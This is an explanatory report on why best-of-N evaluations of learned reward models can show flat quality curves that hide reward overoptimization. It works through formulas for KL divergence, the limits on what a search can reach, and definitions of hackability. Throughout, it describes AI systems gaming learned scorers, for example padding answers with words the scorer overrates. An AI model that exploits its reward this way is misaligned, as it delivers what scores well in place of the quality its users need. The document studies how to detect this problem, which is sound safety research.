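# How restricted search can hide reward overoptimization in evaluations

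## Learned rewards, overoptimization and the flat curve

Reward overoptimization is a drop in the real quality of an AI system's output caused by optimizing too hard for a learned measure of quality. It can happen wherever one model proposes outputs and another scores them, as in chatbots, image generators, translation systems and robot controllers. Many papers call it reward hacking, or treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. To test for it, researchers commonly use a search that picks the highest-scoring output from larger and larger pools, and check whether real quality drops. If quality stays level, they often call the score robust, but quality can also stay level because the search never reaches the outputs that the score misjudges.

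### Learned rewards and best-of-N

A learned reward is a model's score for an output. Engineers use it in place of the quality they care about because measuring that quality every time would cost too much. Other names for it are proxy reward, verifier and scorer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains the usual method for language models. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training then fits a function r so that the probability of answer A beating answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In practice, r is a pretrained language model with a new final layer that returns a single number. The fit depends only on differences between scores, so the scores rank answers but have no natural zero. The comparisons also do little to constrain the scores for kinds of answer that no annotator saw.

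The true reward is the quality that matters, measured by a source that the search does not optimize. It could be whether the robot finished the task, whether the sum is correct, or how a much stronger "gold" model scores the answer. The base policy is the model that proposes outputs before any selection or training against the learned reward. In a chatbot, it is usually a language model already trained to imitate human-written answers.

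Best-of-N is the simplest way to search against a learned reward. It draws N candidate outputs from the base policy, scores each one and returns the highest scorer, with no retraining. With more candidates, the winner is more likely to be one whose score overstates its quality. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this risk to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the item most.

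In an invented example, a question has a short right answer, and the learned reward gives 1 point for being correct plus 0.01 for every word. The true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The base policy gives a correct ten-word answer 60% of the time (score 1.1) and otherwise almost always gives a wrong ten-word answer (score 0.1). Once in a thousand tries, it gives a wrong answer of 150 words, which gets the highest score, 1.5. The averages below include a second base policy that gives the long wrong answer only once in a million tries.

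| N | Learned reward, ramble 1 in 1,000 | True reward, ramble 1 in 1,000 | Learned reward, ramble 1 in 1,000,000 | True reward, ramble 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.99 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.14 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.35 | 0.37 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

With the first base policy, drawing ten samples raises true reward substantially, but drawing a thousand lowers it sharply because the scorer then picks the ramble nearly two times in three. With the second, true reward is flat from ten samples on, even though the scorer and its flaw are the same.

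True reward falls in the third column because the search pushed the learned reward higher, which is overoptimization. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) says the sign of overoptimization in practice is that the learned reward rises from one stage of optimization to the next while the independently measured reward falls. An inaccurate scorer does not always cause this. Wahi points out that a scorer that is off by the same constant for every output still ranks the outputs perfectly, so best-of-N can do no harm with it.

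### The reference experiment

Most later work starts from the curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton published in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring true reward along a whole curve would have taken too many human judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. Then they optimized a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

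They optimized in two ways: by best-of-N, and by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's own weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Under both methods the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on climbing. To put the curves on a common kind of axis, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the base policy, which for best-of-N follows from N alone. With d as the square root of that divergence and R as the gain in gold score over the base policy, they fitted:

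- best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α sets how fast true reward improves at first, and β sets how strongly the decline offsets that improvement. Both constants differ between reward models and between methods, and the same distance does not mean the same amount of optimization under the two methods.

The first curve is a parabola with slope α − 2βd. It peaks at d = α/(2β), where its height is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper labels α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) At d = α/β, the output is no better than the base policy's. The second curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its height is β times that distance. Its slope is infinite at the origin, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds very close to the base policy.

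The best-of-N curve falls slowly after its peak. If the peak is at N = 100, then by the fitted formula a search with 1,000 samples keeps about 92% of the peak gain, and one with 10,000 keeps about 74%. The gain would disappear entirely only at around five million samples. In a study that stopped at ten times the best N, the loss to detect would therefore be only about 8%.

The best-of-N form has good evidence behind it within its setting. The team guessed the form from runs with N up to 1,000, about 6 nats, then ran best-of-N up to 60,000, about 10 nats, and found that it still fitted. They also found that β shrank smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, and took this to mean that larger reward models are more robust. A language model five times the size peaked at almost the same KL.

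The curves are averages over many prompts, and the gold score for a single prompt can rise and fall as the number of candidates grows. One of the paper's samples asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 candidates and a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-N returned a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48 and a proxy score of 0.23. With 100 candidates it returned a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 it returned a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Problems with length also occur outside invented examples. Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimized models write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

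The main weakness of the design is that the gold model is itself a learned reward. Any mistake it shares with the proxies counts as true quality, and the experiment cannot measure the gap between the gold model's labels and what people want.

### What later work has kept

The early rise has held up well. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the overall pattern with openly available models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The newest rerun, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), uses a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and N up to 8,192. It keeps the growth with the square root of KL and adds a ceiling that depends on the training data. In its simplified model, where true rewards are independent Gaussian draws, the gain cannot exceed σ√(2·min{K,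 log(1 + 2pM)}), where K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, σ the spread of true reward and p the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further search no longer raises this limit, and Aouad and colleagues write that performance can "plateau or degrade". A shortage of preference data can therefore cause a plateau, whatever the scorer's flaws.

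The fall is less regular. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under conditions that best-of-N meets, true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. It can therefore improve steadily, rise then fall, fall then rise, or decline from the start. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites their work for a stronger claim, that a rise followed by a decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-N.

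Where the turn comes can vary enormously. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 answers per problem, across 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, using current reward models. Correct answers had the higher average score, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out, and with enough samples the more spread-out group supplies the winner. If both groups are Gaussian, with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

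n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

With means one unit apart, the formula gives about 7 samples when the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 268,000, far more than most tests draw, when they differ by 0.2. The formula is a leading-order estimate, but the sensitivity to this difference is real. In the experiments, accuracy rose slowly, levelled off or fell, while selection by actual correctness improved rapidly.

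Retraining the reward model on fresh outputs helps. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), overoptimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds. The problem also occurs outside text. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) had a robot planner search harder against rewards learned from human and synthetic preference labels, and true return fell by up to 76%. The learned rewards still agreed with 75% to 97% of held-out labels, so ordinary accuracy was a poor indicator of the problem.

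### The flat curve and the argument from it

A curve is flat when true reward shows no clear change as the number of samples, N, grows. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide a nearly flat example in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*. They ran best-of-N on a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. To score the samples, they used a physics simulator with deliberate errors, such as 10 cm of noise in the predicted positions of objects. Across 60 simulated task cases and three kinds of error, the robot finished without breaking a safety rule in 43.8% of episodes at N = 1 and 47.0% at N = 75. With an error-free simulator, it did so in 49.8% of episodes at N = 75.

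So a scorer that the experimenters knew to be faulty produced a nearly flat curve. Within the pool, success on one group of human-safety tasks fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75. That is a drop from 41 to 35 successes out of 50, which could be due to chance, and the group was picked to show the effect. The record of individual decisions is better evidence. Under position noise, Khattar and colleagues applied a rule that took only actions predicted to be safe, and counted how often the chosen action was actually unsafe. The count rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

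Claims of robustness mostly rest on tests that each developer designs alone. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey, reports that in robotics, developers present resistance to hacking as a property of their own reward model, and no shared benchmark holds the candidates fixed and compares how exploitable the scorers are. In a language-model study by Coste and colleagues, the result depended on the test. They combined five reward models cautiously, either taking the lowest of the five scores or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, and saw no fall in true reward under best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples. Anyone who had run only that test could have called the ensembles robust. The paper also reports that the same ensembles did overoptimize under reinforcement learning with no penalty for leaving the base policy, though less than single reward models.

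The reasoning from a flat curve to a robust reward has three premises:

1. More samples mean more optimization pressure, that is, a stronger shift of the search's choices toward high learned reward.
2. If bad outputs with high scores existed, the search would find them.
3. A fall in true reward would be visible in the data.

Therefore the reward is robust.

The argument has some merit. Gao and colleagues took a smaller β as a sign of robustness when they were comparing reward models under one search, which had already produced clear falls. A single flat curve comes with no such comparison. The first two premises both fail in the invented example, where the base policy rambles once in a million tries. The learned reward stays at 1.10 between 10 and 1,000 samples, and the pool almost never contains a ramble.

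The first premise needs testing first, because a search that applies no extra pressure tests nothing. "Robust" has to be defined next, because the definition determines which bad outputs the second premise covers. The second and third premises can then be tested against searches that stay close to the base policy, are penalized for leaving it, or move in small steps.

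## How hard a search pushes on a reward

The first premise of the argument from a flat curve is that more samples mean more optimization pressure. For best-of-N this is true in a weak sense, since adding candidates never lowers the winner's expected learned reward. But N doesn't determine how much the pressure grows, because two searches with the same N can shift their choices by very different amounts.

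### Distance from the base policy

Researchers usually measure pressure by the KL divergence between the selected outputs and the base policy. Selection multiplies the probability of each output by some factor, and the KL divergence is the logarithm of that factor, averaged over the outputs that the search selects. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* offers an intuition for its size. If a search keeps drawing until an output lands in some target set, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that set's probability. Best-of-N roughly picks from the top 1/N of outputs, so its divergence should be about log N. The exact figure is a little lower:

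KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

If no two outputs have the same score, we can derive the formula from each output's rank u, the fraction of base-policy outputs that score below it. The rank of a single draw is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best of N draws has a rank below u only if all N draws do, which happens with probability u^N, so the winner's rank has density N·u^(N−1). This density is also the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of an output at rank u. Averaged over the winner's rank, its logarithm is log N + (N − 1)·E[log u], where E[log u] = −1/N, which gives the formula log N − (N − 1)/N.

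The table lists the divergence and the expected top score of N draws from a Gaussian distribution, in standard deviations above the mean. The last column gives the maximum share of the time that an output with a base probability of one in a million can be chosen.

| N | KL (nats) | Expected top score | √(2 log N) | Ceiling for a one-in-a-million output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 0.0004% |
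| 16 | 1.8 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 0.0016% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 2.34 | 2.88 | 0.0064% |
| 256 | 4.5 | 2.83 | 3.33 | 0.026% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 0.1% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.27 | 4.69 | 5.8% |

Both measures grow slowly. A sixtyfold increase in samples, from 1,000 to 60,000, raises the expected top score by about one standard deviation. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the classical bound behind this slow growth: the expected top score is at most √(2 log N), and the gap between them shrinks to zero as N grows.

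*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) connects the two measures by proving that if scores have Gaussian-like tails with spread σ, changing the output distribution can't raise the average score by more than σ√(2·KL). For best-of-N at N = 256, that limit is 3.02 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 2.83. The gain could exceed the limit only if the scores had heavier tails.

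### Reach

Best-of-N can only return an output that it has drawn. An output with base probability p appears among N draws with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is at most N·p. So best-of-N can raise the probability of any output by at most a factor of N, however high its score.

Suppose that every prompt in a test has an exploit, an output that the scorer wrongly rates above everything else, with a base probability of one in a million. At N = 64, the search picks it at most 0.0064% of the time. Over 1,000 prompts, the expected number of exploits picked is at most 0.064, so the test will very likely miss the flaw. For a 50% chance of finding the exploit on a single prompt, the search would need about 693,000 samples. The N-fold limit also applies to sets of outputs, so the risk depends on the total probability of all the outputs that share a flaw. For example, a thousand different rambling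 outputs, each with a probability of one in a million, have a combined probability of one in a thousand.

Training has no such limit, because each update changes the policy that supplies the next samples. A typical language model gives every allowed sequence some positive probability, so the exploit was possible before training, and training makes it likely enough to matter. Wahi therefore cautions against describing training as adding new outputs to what the model can produce.

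Training needs something to start from. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that, under a common reinforcement-learning method, traits correlated with reward became more common even though the reward function did not include them. In the paper's example of a policy that is just a table of probabilities, a trait that no output displayed could not become more or less common. An exploit presumably has to appear in the training samples, or share features with outputs that appear there, before training can amplify it.

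Once training has found an exploit, it can make the exploit common with only a modest KL divergence from the base policy. Raising an output's probability from one in a million to one half, while keeping the others in proportion, gives a divergence of 6.2 nats. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a similar divergence, 5.9 nats, but picks that output at most 0.1% of the time.

### Comparing different kinds of search

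Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how much different methods optimize. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N, both to raise the gold score and later to lower it. The KL of best-of-N grows with log N, while that of reinforcement learning without a KL penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They also argue more generally that changes to a policy unrelated to the reward add KL without moving the proxy or gold score, while a tiny, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially.

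Wahi similarly argues that distance from the starting point is not enough to rank search methods by vulnerability. A search may move far and stay where the scorer is accurate, or barely move and still concentrate probability on a nearby exploit.

In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI's reinforcement-learning runs typically reached about 10 nats before true reward began to fall. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 samples to get that far, and OpenAI concludes that it suits only a small amount of optimization. A best-of-N test can still be informative below 10 nats, because best-of-N gets more out of each nat at small distances. But a flat best-of-N curve up to a few hundred samples is weak evidence of what would happen if reinforcement learning optimized against the same scorer.

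Gao and colleagues also suggest measuring optimization by the proxy score, the learned reward that both methods optimize directly. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. But reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score as best-of-N, and it later peaked at a higher gold score.

The proxy score also needs no extra computation, because the search already produces it. If it has hardly risen between N = 16 and N = 256, the extra samples have added little pressure. A large rise can also reveal strong pressure where the nominal change was small. Wahi describes a production system in which one change to a prompt raised a judge model's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge model favoured, and the system's precision at finding defects stayed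 the same. The main drawback is that raw proxy scores cannot be compared between scorers, because each scorer has its own units and zero point.

### Nominal and realized pressure

The KL formula assumes that no two candidates tie, which fails whenever the base policy repeats an output. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-N returns the better one with probability 1 − 2^(−N), and the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 4.5 nats at N = 256.

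Real models show the same gap on prompts with short answers. When Beirami and colleagues gave a 9-billion-parameter model the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already well above their better estimates at about 20 samples. They prove that the formula's error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. For this bound to guarantee an error below 0.1 nats at N = 64, every output must have a probability below about one in 80,000. The prompt about France will not meet that condition, though prompts with long free-form answers may well do so.

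Another of their examples is closer to the problem of flat curves. A model has 200 possible outputs, and the three highest-scoring ones have base probabilities of one in 100,000, one in 1,000 and one in ten, with the rarest scoring best. As N grows, the divergence levels off twice, climbing again at around 1,000 samples and at around 100,000 as the search begins to find the next rare output. A study that stopped at a few hundred samples would show a plateau but neither of the later increases.

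Preference training can make repetition much worse. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) analyses the standard training objective, which rewards preferred answers and penalizes KL divergence from a reference model. Under the ideal trained policy, an answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times p^(1/β), where p is the fraction of people who prefer the answer and β is the strength of the penalty. If the reference model gives two answers equally often, 80% of people prefer the first, and β = 0.1, the ideal policy gives the first answer 99.9999% of the time. Best-of-N sampling from this policy will then draw the second answer about once in a million samples.

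The average number of different candidates in a search can be calculated from their probabilities. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) gives the expected number of distinct next tokens in K samples as the sum, over all tokens v, of 1 − (1 − p_v)^K, where p_v is the probability of v. The same formula works for whole outputs. If one output has probability 0.99 and ten others share the rest equally, 64 samples contain only 1.6 different outputs on average, so the search has little to choose between.

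Tied scores have the same effect even when the outputs differ. With a pass/fail scorer, best-of-N can at most return a random output that passes. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that the chi-squared divergence (another measure of distance) between best-of-N and the base policy never exceeds (1 − a)/a, where a is the share of the base policy's outputs that pass. If a fifth of outputs pass, the limit is 4, however large N is.

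How hard a search pushes also depends on the selection rule. Soft best-of-N draws its answer at random from the pool, with probability proportional to e^(β·score), where β now sets how sharply it favours high scores. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) proves that if scores lie between 0 and R, its KL divergence is at most log(N/(1 + (N − 1)e^(−βR))). With βR = 1, this bound is 0.99 nats at N = 256 and never exceeds 1 nat, however large N gets. In the paper's experiment with a small language model and a weak reward model, quality fell at large N under ordinary best-of-N, and softer selection with the same reward model reduced the fall.

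Realized pressure can often be estimated from the run. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only N and the base policy's probability of the selected output, ε. A simpler, slightly looser version averages log((1 − (1 − ε)^N)/ε) over the selected outputs. For an answer that the base policy gives half the time, this version gives 0.69 nats at N = 64, while the standard formula gives 3.2.

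### From distance to possible harm

For a flat curve, the useful question about distance is how far it lets true reward move. Bakshi and Bose prove a simple result of this kind, their Lemma 1. Take a pool of N candidates that the search has already drawn. Each starts with weight 1/N, and the search multiplies the weight of candidate i by some factor w_i. The distance moved is the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the new weights and the old ones:

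s = √((1/N) · Σ(w_i − 1)²)

The measure of how hard a search pushes on a reward is 0 if the search doesn't change the candidates' weights. If the search puts all the weight on one of N candidates, the measure is √(N − 1), which is about 16 for picking the single best of 256.

The scorer's error on a candidate is its learned reward minus its true reward, in the same units. Let σ_e be the standard deviation of that error across the pool, and let a gain be the weighted average after selection minus the plain average before it. Then

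|true gain − estimated gain| ≤ σ_e · s.

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The difference between the two gains is the average of (w_i − 1) times the error's deviation from its mean, and the inequality bounds that average by the product of the spreads of w_i and the error. An error that all candidates share does not affect the difference.

Suppose the scores in a pool of 256 candidates have a standard deviation of 1, and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The winner's score is typically 2.83 above the average, and by the lemma, the true gain can differ from that by up to 0.5 × 16 = 8. True reward could therefore fall by about 5. In this worst case, the scorer is almost exactly right about 255 candidates, apart from a shared offset, and greatly overrates the winner. If the errors were instead independent Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, a formula in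 Gao and colleagues gives a true gain of about 2.1. The distance moved is the same in both cases, so it gives only an upper limit on the harm.

A gentler search on the same pool can guarantee a better true reward. If it spreads weight evenly over the best 32 candidates, the distance is only √7, or about 2.6. The estimated gain drops to about 1.6 and the largest possible discrepancy to 1.3, so true reward must rise by at least about 0.3.

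When a search picks the top-scoring candidate of N, the guarantee weakens as N grows, because the possible discrepancy grows with √(N − 1) while the top score grows only with about √(2 log N). The lemma guarantees a gain only if the error spread is below about 18% of the spread in scores at N = 256, and below about 10% at N = 1,000. Bakshi and Bose also show that once the errors vary as much as the scores, no weighting of the candidates can guarantee a gain.

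The figure of 16 applies to a pool the search has already drawn. The selected outputs are less concentrated when they are averaged over all the pools the search might have drawn and measured against the base policy. Mroueh's bound on the chi-squared divergence is then (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), which gives a distance of 11.3 at N = 256. Papers that report a chi-squared distance need to specify which of the two they use.

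*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) had already linked the error to N. It bounds how far best-of-N can fall short of a good comparison policy, using two terms. One shrinks as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The other is √(N·ε²), where ε² now stands for the scorer's mean squared error on the base policy's outputs. The paper also constructs cases in which best-of-N does lose about that much. Lemma 1 is tighter in that it ignores shared errors and falls to zero when the search does not move.

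Other measures besides chi-squared distance would also be reasonable here. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that chi-squared distance appears because these papers measure error by its mean square, and that there is no independent reason to prefer it. If the errors had Gaussian-like tails, a bound based on KL would apply, and the possible discrepancy in the example would shrink from 8 to about 1.7. That bound fails when errors are heavy-tailed, as they are for a scorer with a rare, large flaw.

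The same inequality applies to true reward, so selection can change average true reward by at most s times the standard deviation of true reward across the pool. Suppose a pass/fail scorer passes 80% of candidates and the search picks one of those at random. Then s is 0.5 at any N, and average true reward can move by at most half a standard deviation, whether the scorer is good or bad. A pool of nearly identical candidates also keeps the curve flat, because the standard deviation of true reward is small.

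## What a robust reward is and what curve it should give

The second premise of the argument from a flat curve is that a search would find any bad outputs with high scores. Nearly every learned reward gives high scores to some bad outputs among all possible texts or robot movements, so the premise makes sense only once we specify which outputs and which searches count.

### Robust relative to what

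Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Two reward functions are hackable relative to a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the average reward under one function while lowering it under the other. Otherwise, they are unhackable.

In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If the robot's only options are to clean nothing, the attic, or both the attic and the bedroom, the same proxy is unhackable, because the robot no longer has the option that exposed the flaw.

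Without a limit on the policies, almost no proxy is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies that may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same average. This is because average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, so unless two rewards point in the same direction, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Useful unhackable proxies exist for finite sets of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this last result by adding the condition that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. Skalse and colleagues leave open when a hackable proxy is safe under "only limited optimization", which is all that any best-of-N test applies.

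*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, gives a weaker definition. It considers only proxies that correlate with true reward on the base policy's outputs. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true reward than the base policy. If true reward rises from the base policy's 0.60 to 0.99 during a search and then falls to 0.65, this definition does not count the result as hacking, even though most of the gain is lost.

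In the invented example of the rambling answers, the scorer is hackable under both definitions, even when the base policy rambles once in a million tries. The policy with the highest learned reward always rambles, and its true reward is zero. Yet best-of-N gave a flat curve up to 1,000 samples. This can happen because the curve records what one search did, while both definitions concern what a policy could do. Wahi makes the same distinction between the policies that a method can represent and those that an optimizer finds.

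A testable definition of a robust reward has to include the search. In this report, a learned reward is robust for a given base policy, search method and range of optimization pressure if true reward never falls by more than a stated tolerance as pressure rises through that range. The definition should also specify the prompts, because a scorer can be reliable on arithmetic but poor on poetry.

### Safe systems and safe rewards

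People who report a flat curve may be claiming either that this system is safe with this search or that this reward is safe to optimize.

A flat curve is direct evidence for the claim about the system. Suppose a company plans to answer customers' questions with best-of-16, and tests best-of-N up to 64 on a fair sample of those questions, using the same language model and scorer. If average quality holds up, the company has good reason to expect the same in use. The scorer may overrate some bizarre answer that the model almost never writes, but this matters little because customers will almost never see that answer. Engineers limit what a search can reach to keep such answers out, so it would be unfair to treat the limit as a defect of the product.

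The evidence holds only while the search stays within the same limits. The company might replace the language model, raise N to 1,000 or use the scorer as the reward in reinforcement learning. Each change lets the search select outputs that the test rarely or never sampled. The claim that the reward is safe to optimize covers all of these uses, but one flat curve is evidence only about the search that produced it.

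Huang and colleagues ran two searches against the same reward model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Under best-of-N, accuracy rose at first and then fell as N grew. Their own method, which penalizes concentrating on outputs that the base policy rarely produces, stopped raising the learned reward beyond a certain point, and its accuracy did not fall. A team that had run only this second search could have wrongly concluded that the reward model was robust, when it was the search that prevented the fall in accuracy.

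### The curve that a good scorer produces

A robust reward should give a rising curve, not a flat one, for as long as larger pools contain better candidates. *From Curiosity to Caution* notes that with a perfect scorer, picking the top-scoring candidate is the best possible way to choose from a pool. If 5% of a model's answers are correct, best-of-N with a perfect scorer is right 5% of the time at N = 1, 56% at N = 16 and 96% at N = 64. The curve levels off only when nearly every pool contains a correct answer.

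A flat curve therefore needs an explanation before it can be used to judge robustness. The candidates may be nearly identical, or already as good as they can be. The scorer may be unable to tell good candidates from bad ones, or its good and bad choices may cancel out. A scorer that returns random numbers is useless, yet it gives a flat curve at every N. A constant reward is just as useless, yet by Skalse and colleagues' definition it is unhackable with respect to every other reward. Comparing the curve with the result of choosing candidates by true reward helps separate these cases.

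A flat true reward can even be a symptom of hacking. Wahi points out that an exploit may raise the learned reward without changing task quality, so a flat true reward is not reassuring by itself when the learned reward is rising.

A scorer can also be imprecise without doing any harm. Gao and colleagues analyse a score that equals true quality plus independent noise, which they call the regressional case. When the search picks a high score, it selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If both are Gaussian, the expected quality of an output with score s is

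E[quality | s] = average quality + (s − average score) · V_q / (V_q + V_n),

where V_q is the variance of quality and V_n the variance of the noise. The fraction is always positive, so a higher score always means higher expected quality. Noise makes the search less efficient, but it never turns the curve downward.

The size of the gain follows from the formula. Let ρ be the correlation between score and quality, σ the standard deviation of quality, and m(N) the expected top value of N standard Gaussian draws. Then best-of-N improves average quality by

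gain = ρ · σ · m(N).

Since m(N) grows slowly with N, a weak scorer gives a curve that looks flat. Between N = 16 and N = 256, m(N) rises from 1.77 to 2.83. Over that range, quality improves by 0.95 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.9, but by only 0.11 if it is 0.1. A study would need about 1,400 independently scored outputs at each N to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller improvement. In this model, both scorers are robust at any N, but the one with the flatter curve is worse.

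Gao and colleagues used the regressional case to interpret their results. Their gold scores fell, so well-behaved noise could not be the only cause. They expect most of the decline came from pushing the proxy outside its training data. For example, if longer answers tend to be better in the training data, a scorer may learn to prefer longer answers even at lengths where the extra words no longer help.

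The Gaussian assumption is essential. Suppose that quality is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and that the scorer mistakenly adds 10 points to one output in a thousand, so that the noise is also independent of quality. Up to about a hundred samples, the pool rarely contains one of these outputs, and average quality under best-of-N rises from 1.5 at N = 10 to 2.3 at N = 100. By N = 3,000, the pool usually contains a few, and the winner is the best of only those, so average quality drops to 0.9. At N = 10,000 there are about ten to choose from, and average quality climbs back to 1.5. A study that stopped at 100 samples would have found a rising curve and missed the drop.

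### A contest between top scores

For problems with right and wrong answers, Yano and colleagues explain the shape of the curve by comparing the scores of correct and wrong candidates. Best-of-N returns a correct answer only if the top-scoring correct candidate outscores every wrong one. With few samples, the result depends on typical scores. Going from one sample to two improves accuracy if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. With many samples, the top score comes from whichever group has the heavier upper tail, meaning more extremely high scores.

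This gives four kinds of curve, which the paper calls phases. If both groups' scores are Gaussian, the means determine the early direction and the standard deviations the late one:

| Accuracy as N grows | Average score | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Correct answers higher | Correct answers at least as large |
| Rises, then falls | Correct answers higher | Wrong answers larger |
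| Falls, then rises | Wrong answers higher | Correct answers larger |
| Falls throughout | Wrong answers higher | Wrong answers at least as large |

The curve that rises and then falls is the one Yano and colleagues call reward hacking. To estimate when the wrong answers catch up, they approximate the top of n draws by the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. Setting the two tops equal gives

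μc + σc·√(2 log n) = μw + σw·√(2 log n),

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. Solving for n gives the crossover formula from the first section, written here as N*.

Yano and colleagues point out that N* is a leading-order estimate, not the exact N at which accuracy peaks. The table shows how much the two can differ. It gives best-of-N accuracy, calculated by numerical integration, when half the candidates are correct. Scores for correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while scores for wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a larger standard deviation.

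| Gap in standard deviations | N* | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 256 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 65% | 61% | 50% | 35% | 21% |
| 0.25 | 3,000 | 69% | 74% | 74% | 71% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 270,000 | 70% | 76% | 78% | 78% | 77% |

All three scorers are in the hacking phase, so accuracy tends to zero for each as N grows. A test that stopped at N = 64 would reveal the problem only for the scorer with a gap of 0.5. With a gap of 0.25, accuracy is 74% at both 16 and 64 samples, because the scorer's additional mistakes almost exactly cancel its additional successes. Accuracy for this scorer peaks at around 32 samples, long before N*, but falls only about 7 points by N = 1,000. For small gaps, N* is therefore better read as a rough guide to when wrong answers dominate than as the point where accuracy starts to fall.

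Real scorers vary just as widely. The paper lists the means and variances of the scores that several reward models gave to correct and wrong answers. For an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scoring answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, N* calculated from these figures was about 125 on GSM8K and about 25,000 on the harder MATH benchmark. When an older model, Pythia-12B, wrote the MATH answers, the standard deviations of the scores for correct and wrong answers were almost equal, and N* was larger than any feasible number of samples. The estimate can therefore change greatly with the base policy, even when the scorer and benchmark stay the same.

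These estimates are rough because the figures pool many problems, while each answer competes only with other answers to the same problem. The scores of Llama-3's answers were also skewed towards the low end, so part of the large spread among wrong answers comes from very low scores, which never win. The real crossovers may therefore come later than the formula suggests.

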